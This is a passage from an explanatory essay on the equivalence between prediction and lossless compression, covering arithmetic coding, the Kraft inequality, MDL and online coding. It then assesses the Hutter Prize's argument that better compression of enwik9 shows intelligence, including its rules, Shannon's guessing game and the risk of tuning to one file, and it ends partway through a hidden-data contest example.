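# Compression as prediction and the Hutter Prize: the equivalence argument and its limits when the data change

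## How a predictor becomes a compressor

Lossless compression, used in Zip archives and PNG images, rewrites a file in fewer bits while allowing a program to restore the original exactly. Prediction here means assigning probabilities to what comes next, such as the next letter of a text or the next pixel of an image. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides ways to turn a good predictor for some data into a good compressor for the same data, and to extract a predictor from a good compressor.

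The Hutter Prize, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter started in 2006, rests on the link between prediction and compression. It pays for ever smaller lossless encodings of a fixed extract from the English Wikipedia, now one billion bytes long, on the view that better compression takes more intelligence. One objection is that a short encoding of one file guarantees nothing about other files, especially those from a different source or picked by an opponent. The strength of this objection depends on the exact form of the link, which a few short proofs establish.

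### Probabilities and their price in bits

A probability model assigns a probability to every possible string of a given length, and these probabilities add up to one. Most models work one symbol at a time, using the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next symbol. The probability of the whole string is the product of the probabilities assigned to the symbols that appear in it.

The log loss of a model, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to what occurred. An event with probability 1/2 has a log loss of one bit, an event with probability 1/1024 has a log loss of ten bits, and a certain event has a log loss of zero. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the log loss of a file is the sum of the log losses of its symbols.

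Now suppose that the data come from a source, a random process that emits each symbol $x$ with probability $p(x)$. The entropy of the source is the average log loss of a model that has the source's own probabilities:

$$H(p)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

Someone who uses a different model $q$ pays the cross-entropy instead:

$$H(p,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{q(x)}$$

The difference between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

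$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

KL divergence is never negative. The logarithm is concave, so the average of $\log_2(q/p)$ cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of $q/p$. That average is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero. Any model that differs from the true probabilities therefore uses more bits on average.

Take a source with two letters, where A has probability 3/4 and B has probability 1/4. With the right model an A costs 0.415 bits and a B costs 2 bits, and the entropy comes to 0.811 bits per letter. A model that treats the letters as a fair coin pays 1 bit per letter, so the KL divergence is 0.189 bits. (The same kind of surcharge falls due when the source changes and the model stays as it was.)

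For real text nobody knows $p$, so people estimate the entropy by finding better and better models. *Compressing streams* (Murray, 2010), a set of Edinburgh lecture slides, gives figures for English. Letter frequencies alone yield 4.11 bits per character, and frequencies of adjacent pairs reduce that to about 3.8. By 1987, programs that used several preceding characters had reached about 2.2. Shannon's 1951 estimate of the entropy was about 1 bit per character.

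Entropy and cross-entropy are averages over a source, whereas log loss is computed for one string under one model. Log loss is therefore well defined even if no random process produced the string.

### Arithmetic coding by hand

Arithmetic coding turns the bits, so far only logarithms, into actual zeros and ones. The idea goes back to Peter Elias in the early 1960s, and Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco made it practical in the 1970s. *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression* (Witten, Neal and Cleary, 1987) included working code, when many practitioners still believed that nothing could improve on the older Huffman method.

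Sender and receiver share the model with P(A) = 3/4 and P(B) = 1/4, and the message is AAB. The procedure starts by dividing the interval from 0 up to 1 in proportion to these probabilities, so A gets 0 to 0.75 and B gets 0.75 to 1.

1. The first letter is A, so the sender keeps 0 to 0.75 and cuts it again in the same proportion. A now gets 0 to 0.5625.
2. The second letter is A, so the sender keeps 0 to 0.5625. In the next cut A gets 0 to 0.421875, and B gets the rest.
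3. The third letter is B, so the sender keeps 0.421875 to 0.5625.

Each cut multiplies the width of the interval by the probability of the letter, so the width of this last interval is the probability of AAB, 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.140625. The log loss of AAB is minus the base-2 logarithm of this probability, which is 2.83 bits.

The last step is to identify the interval in as few bits as possible. Binary fractions whose digits after the point begin with 1000 run from 0.5 to 0.5625. That range fits inside the interval for AAB, so the four bits 1000 identify the message no matter what follows them. Three bits are not enough, because the fractions that begin with 011 run from 0.375 to 0.5 and those that begin with 100 run from 0.5 to 0.625, and both ranges extend outside the interval.

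The receiver decodes 0.5 by repeating the cuts. The number is below 0.75, so the first letter is A. It is also below 0.5625, so the second is A, and above 0.421875, so the third is B. The receiver must also know when to stop, because 0.5 falls inside the intervals of longer strings too. In this example, both sides can agree in advance that the message has three letters. Witten and colleagues instead add an end-of-message symbol to the alphabet.

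The four-bit code is longer than the three bits needed at one bit per letter, because the string is very short and contains the unlikely letter. AAA has a log loss of 1.25 bits and can be coded as 00, while BBB has a log loss of exactly 6 bits and needs 111111.

What makes the method useful is that the overhead does not grow with the message. Let the final interval have width $w$, which is the probability of the string. Choose a number of bits $\ell$ large enough that $2^{-\ell}$ is at most half of $w$. The points spaced $2^{-\ell}$ apart then lie so close together that one full gap between neighbours must fit inside the interval, and $\ell$ bits name that gap. The smallest whole number that is guaranteed to work is $\lceil\log_2(1/w)\rceil+1$, so

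$$\text{code length} < \log_2\frac{1}{P(\text{string})}+2 .$$

Murray notes that the two extra bits are for the whole file, which may run to millions of bits. A million letters from the source above would take about 811,000 bits. Rounding in computer arithmetic adds a little more, but *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that this is negligible with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

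Huffman coding, by contrast, gives each symbol its own codeword with a whole number of bits. It must therefore use one bit for each A or B, which saves nothing. In general, it can waste up to one bit per symbol, and it does worst when one symbol is nearly certain, which happens often with a good predictor.

The cut can differ at each step. The probabilities can depend on everything sent so far, provided the receiver can compute exactly the same ones, so any predictor that meets this condition will work, from a table of letter frequencies to a neural network with billions of parameters. *Data Compression Explained* (Mahoney, 2010) divides every compressor into a model and a coder. Efficient, nearly optimal coders are known, but no algorithm can find the best model in general. Mahoney's example is the digits of π. With a model that gives each digit probability 0.1, even the best coder needs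 3.32 bits per digit, although a short program can print as many digits as anyone likes.

### From code lengths back to probabilities

Turning a predictor into a compressor requires a code that lets the receiver tell where each codeword in a message ends. A prefix code guarantees this because no codeword is the beginning of another. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives the example of a code that writes a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. If c were 01 instead, the receiver could read 010 as either ab or ca.

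The Kraft inequality limits how short the codewords of a prefix code can be. If $L(x)$ is the length of the codeword for $x$, then

$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)}\le 1 .$$

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves the Kraft inequality with the same picture that arithmetic coding uses. A codeword of length $L$ corresponds to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with that codeword, and this interval has length $2^{-L}$. Since no codeword begins another, the intervals do not overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, given any list of codeword lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can place adjacent intervals of the corresponding sizes from 0 onward, longest interval first, and read a prefix code off them.

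Every prefix code implies a model, with $q(x)=2^{-L(x)}$, because these numbers are positive and add up to at most 1. For example, the code with the words 0, 10 and 11 implies probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the sum is less than 1, the code leaves some possible codewords unused, and scaling the probabilities up until they add to 1 gives a model whose log loss is lower than the code length. No prefix code can have an average length below the entropy of the source, because its average length is at least the average log loss of some model, and no model has a lower average log loss than the true probabilities.

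A compressor therefore cannot give every string a short code. Mahoney reaches the same conclusion by counting. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits and only $2^n-1$ shorter ones, so no lossless program can shorten them all, and fewer than 0.4% of strings can shrink by even one byte. A program that compresses English must lengthen some other strings, just as a model that puts more probability on English must put less on other strings.

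#### Text from gzip

If every compressor implies a predictor, then gzip, the standard file compressor on most Unix systems, should be able to write. The recipe in Delétang and colleagues is simple. Compress the text so far and note the length. Then append each of the 256 possible bytes in turn, compress again, and give byte $b$ a weight of

$$2^{\,L(\text{text})-L(\text{text}+b)} .$$

A compressor can generate text by scaling the weights of the possible next bytes to add to 1, drawing a byte with those probabilities, appending it and repeating. "Language Modeling Is Compression" applies this method to 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords, cut off in mid-sentence. One continuation from gzip contains "iswfommeeaa are nombban hm". Chinchilla, a large language model from Google DeepMind, continues the same passage with grammatical sentences about life peers.

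This result comes mostly from how the recipe derives the probabilities, not from poor compression. Gzip shrinks Wikipedia text to about a third of its original size. Barry (2026), in *Can gzip be a language model?*, points out that gzip's output has a whole number of bytes, and one more letter of input often does not change that number. A byte that leaves the length unchanged has weight 1, a byte that adds one byte to the output has weight 1/256, and no weight in between is possible. If forty different bytes leave the length unchanged, each has about one chance in forty, whether or not it continues a word.

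Looking only one byte ahead can also miss the savings gzip gets from repetition. gzip replaces a repeated phrase with a pointer to its earlier occurrence, which saves space over the phrase as a whole, but the saving does not show up at the first letter. The Kraft inequality applies to complete files, so finding the true implied probability of the next byte requires adding up $2^{-L}$ over all files that begin with the text so far plus that byte. There are far too many such files, so the recipe uses a single comparison instead.

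Barry tried to improve the output with a beam search, which keeps several promising continuations, extends each by every byte that occurs in the corpus, and commits only after comparing whole spans. With Shakespeare as the corpus, the same compressor now produced clearly better lines, such as "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel". But the search cannot fix the underlying model, because gzip exploits only symbol frequencies and the repetition of strings within the last 32 kilobytes. It also tends to copy its own output in a loop, since nearby repeats take the fewest bits to encode, and Barry had to leave most of the generated text out of the compressor's input to prevent this.

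### Paying for the model

As Grünwald notes, anyone who has seen a file can always design a code that writes it as the single bit 1. This proves nothing, because the file has merely moved into the code. A receiver who does not already have the model must get it somehow, so a fair measure of compression has to account for the model. There are two standard ways to do this.

In two-part coding, the sender transmits a model and then the data encoded with it. For example, a sequence of 10,000 binary digits might contain 2,000 ones. A model that gives a one probability 1/5 encodes this sequence in about 7,219 bits. The sender identifies the model by transmitting the number of ones, an integer from 0 to 10,000, which takes 14 bits. The total is 7,233 bits, compared with 10,000 for the raw sequence. A richer model that lets the probability depend on the previous digit needs two such numbers, or about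 14 bits more, so it shortens the total message only if it saves more than that on the data.

This comparison is the minimum description length principle, or MDL, which Rissanen developed from 1978 on. Among candidate hypotheses $H$ for data $D$, it selects the one that minimises

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H),$$

the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data encoded with it. Grünwald's standard example is a curve through a set of points. With $n$ points there is always a polynomial of degree $n-1$ that hits every one of them, but it takes many coefficients to write down, and it usually does badly on new points. A simpler curve with small errors has the shorter total description. The weak spot is $L(H)$, since the result depends on how one chooses to encode hypotheses, and later versions of MDL avoid this by using codes that have no separate part for the model.

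Online coding, also called prequential coding, compresses data without sending the model's parameters. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and the same learning rule. The sender encodes the first symbol with the untrained model, both sides update their models on that symbol, the sender encodes the next symbol with the updated model, and so on. The receiver ends up with the trained model, and the message is longer only because the model predicts the early symbols poorly, so they take more bits to encode.

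An online predictor can set the probability of A at each step to the number of As so far plus one, divided by the number of letters so far plus two. On the sequence AAB, it gives the three letters probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12, for a log loss of 3.58 bits. The best fixed model in hindsight gives A probability 2/3 and has a log loss of 2.75 bits. The difference of 0.83 bits is the regret, which is the predictor's extra code length compared with the best member of some comparison class on the same data. On the sequence of 10,000 digits, the same rule has a regret of only 6.6 bits, so the online code is about 7,226 bits long, slightly shorter than the two-part code.

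The gap is very large for neural networks. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) calculated how many bits it takes to send the labels of a set of images to someone who already has the images. They used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes.

| How the sender pays for the model | MNIST labels | CIFAR-10 labels |
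|---|---|---|
| No model, all ten labels equally likely | 199 kilobits | 166 kilobits |
| Two-part, 32 bits per network weight | over 8,600 kilobits | over 428,000 kilobits |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 kilobits | over 14,000 kilobits |
| Online | 4.1 kilobits | 45.3 kilobits |

The two-part figures cover only the weights, not the labels, and they already exceed the bits needed with no model. The networks on the online line also classify 99.5% of new MNIST images and about 93% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly. Whether a network "compresses its training data" thus depends heavily on how one sends the network. In classical theory, both methods need about $\frac{d}{2}\log_2 n$ bits beyond the entropy for well-behaved models with $d$ parameters and $n$ data points, but deep networks violate the assumptions behind that result.

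The online method also has drawbacks. The receiver must repeat the entire training run, down to the same random numbers, and large networks predict badly when they have seen little data. After 1,000 images, one of Blier and Ollivier's networks encoded each new label in fewer bits than the no-model code, but it needed 5,000 images to make up for the extra bits it had used earlier. Delétang and colleagues considered online training to require too much computation for very large models, so they counted the size of the weights instead. The weights of the largest Chinchilla model take up 140 times as much space as the billion bytes to be compressed.

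Either way of counting the weights towards the code length reveals memorisation. A network can learn to reproduce random labels on its training images perfectly. But Blier and Ollivier prove that, with probability at least $1-2^{-\delta}$, no code can make random labels more than $\delta+1$ bits shorter than their no-model length. The chance that any program saves more than 21 bits on them is therefore below one in a million. When a network fits such labels, their information is stored in the weights and is counted in the code length for the weights.

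Every bit of an online code encodes data, and none is set aside for the model's weights. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) gives a reasonable heuristic for how much of the code's length to attribute to the model. It plots the log loss on each new example as training goes on, and takes the area between this curve and the level where it flattens out as the length of the final model. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove a firmer result for networks that end up fitting their training labels almost perfectly. For these networks, the regret is on average an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights.

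### What the equivalence proves

If sender and receiver can both compute a probability model $q$, arithmetic coding can encode any string $x$ in fewer than $-\log_2 q(x)+2$ bits, where $-\log_2 q(x)$ is the model's log loss on $x$. Conversely, for any prefix code with length function $L$, there is a probability model whose log loss is at most $L(x)$ on every string $x$. Code length and log loss on the same data are therefore the same quantity to within two bits.

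Neither half of the argument requires $x$ to come from a random source or $q$ to describe anything accurately. Grünwald says explicitly that someone who uses a code need not believe in the corresponding distribution. The result is so general because it doesn't need these assumptions, but for the same reason it doesn't extend to data other than $x$.

A model that gives a short code for one body of data need not give a short code for another. Suppose a model gives probability 0.999 to one particular file and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over all other files of the same length. It encodes that file in almost no bits, but it needs about ten bits more for every other file than using no model at all. Counting the model's length as part of the code rules out this trick, because the model would have to contain the file. A short total length then shows that the data contain a regularity, but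 not that other data contain the same one. Grünwald's argument that simple models predict well applies to "future data coming from the same source", and it becomes a theorem only if we also assume that one of the candidate models generated the data. Yang and colleagues likewise need an additional theorem to get from description length to errors on new examples. In their experiments on two sets of photographs, regret and the gap between training and test error had a correlation above 0.9, but the test images resembled the training images.

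The claim that short codes show intelligence needs an account of what intelligence is, which the proofs don't provide. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, a lecture on the competition, agrees that coding is solved and that all the progress now comes from modelling. But Fraser thinks nobody knows whether the winning programs learn syntax, meaning or just the formatting of Wikipedia pages, and asks whether a program that compresses better is more intelligent.

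## The Hutter Prize and the argument from file size to intelligence

Marcus Hutter answers yes to Fraser's question. In the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, he describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent is anything that observes and acts. Acting well requires predicting what will happen, and better prediction means better compression. Someone who recognises a string as the digits of π, for example, can both compress it and predict the next digit.

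This argument draws on a theorem that Hutter proved in 2000. According to *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006), the theorem shows that an agent seeking reward in an unknown but computable environment does best to assume that the shortest program consistent with its observations controls that environment. No algorithm can find that program in general. The agent in the theorem compresses its own observations, whatever they turn out to be, whereas the prize fixes one text in advance. So although the theorem is a reason to care about compression, it gives no reason to expect a record on one text to carry over to other environments.

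### Shannon's guessing game

We can call a text compressor intelligent by human standards only if we know how well people predict text. Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, found a way to measure this by having people guess the next letter in a text. The method draws on the fact that speakers of a language know a great deal about its statistics, even though they can't write them down.

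In the simplest version of Shannon's experiment, the subject guesses the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, learns the right answer, guesses the second letter, and so on. The alphabet has 27 symbols, counting the space. In one passage of 129 symbols, the subject guessed 89 correctly (69%) and made most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash for every correct guess and the actual letter for every wrong one. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same places, could restore the full passage from this reduced text, just as a decompressor restores a file from an archive.

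In the second version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject needed one guess for 79 symbols, two for 8, and more than five for another 8. For the main experiment, Shannon drew 100 samples from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian* and varied how much preceding text the subject could see. When the subject could see 100 letters, the first guess was right in 80 of the 100 samples.

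Guess counts do not determine the entropy, but they do limit it. Suppose that a subject needs one guess for 80% of letters and two guesses for the other 20%. Perhaps every letter was an 80–20 choice, which would make the entropy 0.72 bits per letter. Or perhaps 60% of the letters were certain and the other 40% were fair coin flips between two candidates, which gives the same guess counts but an entropy of only 0.4 bits. Shannon proved that these two extremes are the general pattern. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that take $i$ guesses, an ideal guesser's results confine the entropy $F$ to

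$$\sum_i i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i\;\le\;F\;\le\;\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{1}{q_i}.$$

With 100 letters of context, Shannon estimated lower and upper limits of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, and he acknowledged that they were rough. The upper limit rises from 2.2 to 2.8 bits when the context grows from five letters to six. More context cannot make the next letter less predictable, so the sampling error must be large. The proof of the lower limit also assumes a perfect guesser. Subjects generally scored somewhat worse on newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry than on ordinary literary English.

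Later experiments changed the estimates only a little. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk*, say that Shannon's only subject was his wife. They collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper limit they measured was 1.41 bits per character, with 69 characters of context, and they extrapolated to about 1.22 for unlimited context. They also found that small samples tend to make the estimate too low, and Shannon had only 100 predictions for each context length.

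In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney studied the gap between the two limits by having a compressor play the game. The program ranks the possible letters by probability, so one can count its guesses and also compute its log loss exactly. On *Alice in Wonderland*, the guess counts gave limits of 1.30 and 2.32 bits per character, and the log loss was 1.97. As the model improved, the log loss moved towards the lower limit. Assuming that people predict better than the models and that the trend continues for them, Mahoney put the entropy of English at 1.1 bits per character or less.

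English may have no single entropy value. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used language models to measure how the code length falls as the model gets more preceding text. In many texts it keeps falling with context up to at least 10,000 characters, a hundred times what Shannon's subject had.

People have treated Shannon's upper limit of 1.3 bits per character as the threshold for artificial intelligence. In 2007, when a prize entry reached 1.319 on enwik8, the 100-million-byte file then in use, Baldrson wrote in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* that compression had nearly reached that threshold. The next winner got below 1.3 in 2009 with a program that does nothing except restore one file. The record on the larger file enwik9 is now 0.89 bits per character.

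Mahoney's measurements in *About the Test Data* (Mahoney, 2006) suggest that the different alphabets matter little, even though Wikipedia files contain capitals, digits and markup. Reduced to 27 symbols, a 100-million-byte stretch of Wikipedia usually compressed only a few per cent better than the raw file. A likelier explanation is that Shannon's subject and the compressor had different advantages. The subject had a lifetime of English and 100 letters of a biography, while a compressor near the end of enwik9 has already processed most of a gigabyte in the same house style. Mahoney's rationale sets a better standard, compressing this particular text as well as people can predict it, but in 2006 nobody had measured how well people predict it.

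### From a text model to a Turing test

Mahoney first argued for treating compression as a test of intelligence in a short paper, *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999). Answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as filling the blank in "Roses are ___". The 2006 rationale turns this into an argument about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

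Let $P$ be the probability distribution over everything people might write, including whole dialogues. Mahoney assumes that the human contestant answers according to $P$ and that the judge uses the same $P$ to decide whether an answer sounds human. Now suppose that a machine can compute $P(s)$ for every string $s$. For any question $q$ and answer $a$ it can compute

$$P(a\mid q)=\frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

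and pick its answers with those probabilities. If one dialogue in a billion opens with a certain question, and one in four billion opens with that question followed by "Red", the machine says "Red" a quarter of the time. Its answers then have the same distribution as the person's, so the judge has nothing to go on.

This much is correct, and the division also works for follow-up questions, because $q$ can be the whole conversation so far. Mahoney then relaxes the two assumptions. If people differ, the judge expects some variation and will forgive more, and a judge who is bad at recognising odd answers also helps the machine. Both points seem right for an ideal $P$. But a judge could still identify a machine that only roughly approximates the average of many people, for example if it names two different home towns in one conversation.

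The argument depends on the word "ideal". If a machine's model needs 0.01 bits per character more than the true distribution, roughly the smallest improvement that the prize now rewards, the difference adds up to 20 bits over 2,000 characters of answers. A judge who knew both distributions exactly would, on average, reach odds of about a million to one ($2^{20}$) that a human transcript came from the human. Real judges are much weaker, so a machine might pass with a far worse model. No particular number of bits per character marks the point at which a machine would pass.

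The larger gap is between conversation and Wikipedia. The $P$ in the argument covers dialogues, but encyclopaedia articles contain few questions followed by a conversational reply. A perfect model of encyclopaedia text would continue "What are you doing tonight?" as an encyclopaedia would, perhaps treating it as the title of a song. On real conversations, such a model's expected code length would exceed the optimum by the KL divergence between the two sources, and the argument puts no limit on that divergence. Mahoney does distinguish a solved language model from a system useful for some purpose, and says it is unknown whether the benchmark will lead to AI. There is another gap between the distribution of Wikipedia text and a single file, because the argument needs good probabilities for all strings and the benchmark measures the code length of only one.

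A more modest argument in the same rationale is more convincing. A speech recogniser must choose between "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach", which sound almost alike. By Bayes' rule, it should pick the text $s$ that maximises $P(x\mid s)\,P(s)$, where $x$ is the sound. The first factor describes the acoustics, and the second is a language model of the kind a compressor contains. Character recognition and translation can be factored in the same way. A better language model therefore helps with these tasks, as long as their text resembles its training text.

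Mahoney also explains why people understand language well but compress it badly. Like the twin in Shannon's thought experiment, a decompressor must reproduce the compressor's probabilities exactly. Computers can do this easily, but no two people's predictions match that closely, and even one person's predictions will differ a day later. People's failure to compress text is therefore weak evidence of how well they predict it.

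### What the prize pays for

Jim Bowery, who had proposed a compression prize in 2005, suggested using Wikipedia, and Hutter funded the prize. The contest opened in 2006 with enwik8 and a fund of 50,000 euros. Hutter preferred enwik8 to the full gigabyte partly because many standard compressors crashed on the larger file, and partly because clever programs tend to be slow. In 2020 he multiplied the file size, prize money, time, memory and disk space by ten. Nobody beat the new starting mark for almost a year, so from January 2021 he eased the target by 5,000 bytes a day. Artemiy Margaritov won that May with a program that beat the starting mark by 1.1% even without the concession.

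Under the current Hutter Prize rules, an entrant submits a compressor and the self-extracting archive that it produces from enwik9. The score $S$ is the sum of their sizes. With $L$ as the previous record and $Z$ as the fund of 500,000 euros, the award is

$$Z\times\frac{L-S}{L},$$

and an entry must improve on the record by at least 1%, which is worth 5,000 euros. The fund does not shrink when somebody wins. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll hold the record on the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page with 110,793,128 bytes, from September 2024. Their gain of 1.59% earned 7,950 euros. A new winner has to get below 109,685,197 bytes, and the contest has paid out 29,945 euros in all.

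The decompressor's size counts toward the total because an entrant could otherwise store the file inside it, so any data prepared in advance also adds to the total. *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission, includes 23,002 bytes of neural network weights from earlier training, which reduce the total only if they shrink the compressed file by more than their own size.

Hutter counts the compressor's size as well, because finding the patterns is the harder and more interesting half of the job. If only the archive counted, an entrant could work out the patterns by hand or on a supercomputer and submit the finished result. For the same reason, when an entrant submits the compressor, decompressor and archive as three separate files, the decompressor counts twice unless it is the same program as the compressor. If it counted once, an entrant could hide the whole archive inside the decompressor and submit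 a dummy compressor that outputs an empty file, without increasing the total size.

Each program must finish within 70,000/$T$ hours, where $T$ is the machine's score on the Geekbench 5 speed test. The limit is about 49 hours on one core of the contest's Intel laptop. Programs may use 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk, but no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used to train most neural networks. In 2021, when the limit was 50,000/$T$ hours, Hutter made a one-time exception for a program by Margaritov that took 67 hours on a machine with a limit of 60. Hutter and Mahoney (2021) discuss the program in *Re: HKCP Time*, an exchange of messages.

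These limits on computing are meant to reward ideas over spending. With unlimited computing, an entrant could in principle search through all short programs. One early winner had no suitable computer and cycled seven or eight kilometres to use one with 512 megabytes of memory. Hutter excludes GPUs because they favour algorithms that do the same operation on many numbers at once over others.

The *Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney), an unpaid ranking of compressors on the same file, has no such limits. Its top entry is nncp, a neural network that learns as it compresses. It needs 107.3 million bytes, against 110.4 million for Orav and Knoll's program. The ranking does not count the size of that program's compressor. Dropping the hardware rules has so far reduced the total by less than 3%.

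### Exact copies and human memory

People remember the gist of what they read and forget the wording, so human memory is a lossy compressor. Entrants in a lossless contest seem to waste effort on misspellings and other noise that an intelligent reader would discard.

Hutter gives nine answers in the Hutter Prize FAQ, and the best is that noise adds about the same number of bytes to every contestant's file. One can check this roughly with the timestamps in enwik9, whose 243,426 pages each record the time of their last edit to the second. If each time could be any second in a year, recording it takes about 25 bits, or three quarters of a megabyte for the whole file. No amount of intelligence would save those bytes, but they do not change the ranking because every contestant has to store them. Hutter also points out that any lossy compressor becomes lossless if one adds a list of corrections,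 and that noise can contain information. For instance, people who swap y and z often use a particular national keyboard, and their typing errors may correlate with the topics they write about.

Mahoney also gives a practical reason for requiring lossless compression. If paraphrases were allowed, somebody would have to judge whether they kept the meaning, and the savings would be small. If there are 1,000 ways to express an idea in a sentence, not recording which one was used saves only about 10 bits.

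This shows that the contest is fair, but the worry about priorities remains because the score treats all bits alike. A program gets the same credit for saving 1,000 bytes on usernames as on chemistry, while people mostly remember what they can use. Hutter replies that the contest is about rational intelligence, not copying the brain. He also asserts that lossless compression implies AI and lossy compression does not, but here he assumes what the contest is supposed to show.

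### One file, and programs made for it

The most serious dispute is about the use of a fixed file. The Hutter Prize rules allow entrants to tune a program to enwik9 and let it fail on any other input. Mahoney noticed in 2006 that someone could write a "compressor" that stores a single byte to identify the benchmark file and rejects everything else (the text would then be stored in the decompressor and count towards the score). He thought entrants would instead build programs that can learn from any text, because the knowledge in a language model has to come either from people writing it down or from learning, and fifty years of writing it down had failed.

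Hutter gives a similar reply in the FAQ. He says the top programs may be somewhat tuned to enwik9, but the big gains will come from programs that learn grammar and meaning from the data, which "will compress other text corpora well too". He also argues that enwik9 holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult, so tuning a program to enwik9 moves it towards human performance in human surroundings.

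The claim about learning has decent support. A program that learns during compression predicts each character before it sees it, so it can only save bits on patterns that continue from earlier text into later text. These programs also contain little built-in knowledge. In the 2017 winner on enwik8, the decompressor took up 42,448 bytes out of 15.3 million. When Mahoney stripped enwik9 of its markup, tables, capitals and punctuation, the compression ratios of the leading programs changed only modestly. Per byte, paq8h did 3% worse on the clean text than on the raw file, and ash did 6% better. The programs' compression ability therefore cannot have been mainly skill at handling formatting. However, they dated from 2006, and the clean text came from the same articles as the raw file.

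More recent entries fit the file more closely. Orav and Knoll's notes on *fx2-cmix*, their record program, list a special transform for Wikipedia pages and an updated order of the articles, which is of no use for other articles. Fraser mentions that entrants also save a few bytes by deleting code for compressing other things, such as images, from the programs they build on, which makes the programs less general. He thinks PAQ8, the older family of compressors behind the winners, does not overfit to enwik9 but the recent entries probably do, though he gives no measurements. Running the winners on other English text would be the obvious test, but the rules allow programs that reject such text.

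Fraser also questions whether a model of meaning, or of how an argument develops, would save as much space as it takes up, because Wikipedia is so predictable. Hutter's own example can be read either way. He blanks out twelve words in a passage about HTML and XML documents and asks what it takes to fill them in. Restoring "two" before a list of two items requires counting, and restoring "reference" probably requires some grasp of the topic. But matching strings is enough to make a fair guess at "HTML" and "XML", because those words came before "documents" earlier on. Understanding clearly helps with some of the blanks, but the size of an archive does not show how many of the saved bits came from blanks of that sort.

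The claim about human knowledge is weaker. Of the 243,426 titles in enwik9, 85,560 only redirect the reader to another page. The middle of the file contains a long run of articles on American towns, apparently generated from a table of census data, which are so alike that the compressed size drops sharply there. According to Mahoney's word counts, "Census" occurs 301,709 times in enwik9, more often than lower-case "he", which occurs 281,944 times. Mahoney chose a gigabyte because a person reads, writes and hears about that much language in a lifetime, but this justifies only the quantity of text. Few adults know anything about Summerhill Township in Crawford County, Pennsylvania, and nearly all of them know things that an encyclopaedia leaves out, such as when to let someone else speak.

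*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) complains of too little tuning in the contest, rather than too much. It says that few entrants at that time seemed interested in writing programs specifically for Wikipedia, and that the tags, links and web addresses in the file kept them from seeing the connection with language modelling. It argues that a cleaner text would have led them to use that field's methods. Hutter disagrees, and says that attempts to filter the file or find cleaner sources did not turn out better.

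### Hidden files

The standard protection against tuning is a test set that contestants never see. Hutter rejects it because public text contains many duplicates, so the test set may overlap with the training data. A secret test set can also leak, and some doubt will always remain. If the test comes from a public source such as Wikipedia, a contestant can train a huge network on the entire source. Counting program size prevents all of these problems without secrecy.

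The Hutter Prize counts the decompressor's size, which keeps entrants from gaining by memorising the text. It doesn't keep them from tuning a program to the regularities of one source. A short program that exploits the layout of census articles legitimately saves bytes, but that layout is absent from novels. Hutter also claims that compression subsumes other goals of machine learning, including good performance on data unlike the training data, because the ultimate compressor finds all regularities. However, that compressor is uncomputable, and even the shortest program for enwik9 would need to capture only the regularities of enwik9.

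Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge*, describe a contest that did use hidden data. Contestants could see eight of the sixteen files, and the organisers held back the other eight until the final evaluation. Most of the hidden files were related to the public ones, such as a different segment of Wikipedia, human proteins instead of a virus's, and source code from another project. The rules capped memory at 8 gigabytes and the decompressor at one megabyte, but didn't count the decompressor's size in the score. Contestants submitted 117 working compressors, many of them successive versions from the same groups.

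The most instructive entry is G7-V10, the tenth version from group 7. One public file, labelled D, looked like noise, and ordinary compressors could not shrink it. The group guessed that it came from a standard random number generator, a deterministic program that starts from a number called the seed. Their compressor tries every seed from 0 to 65,535 and finds the right one for file D. It then stores the entire file in 14 bytes, which specify the generator, the seed and the length.

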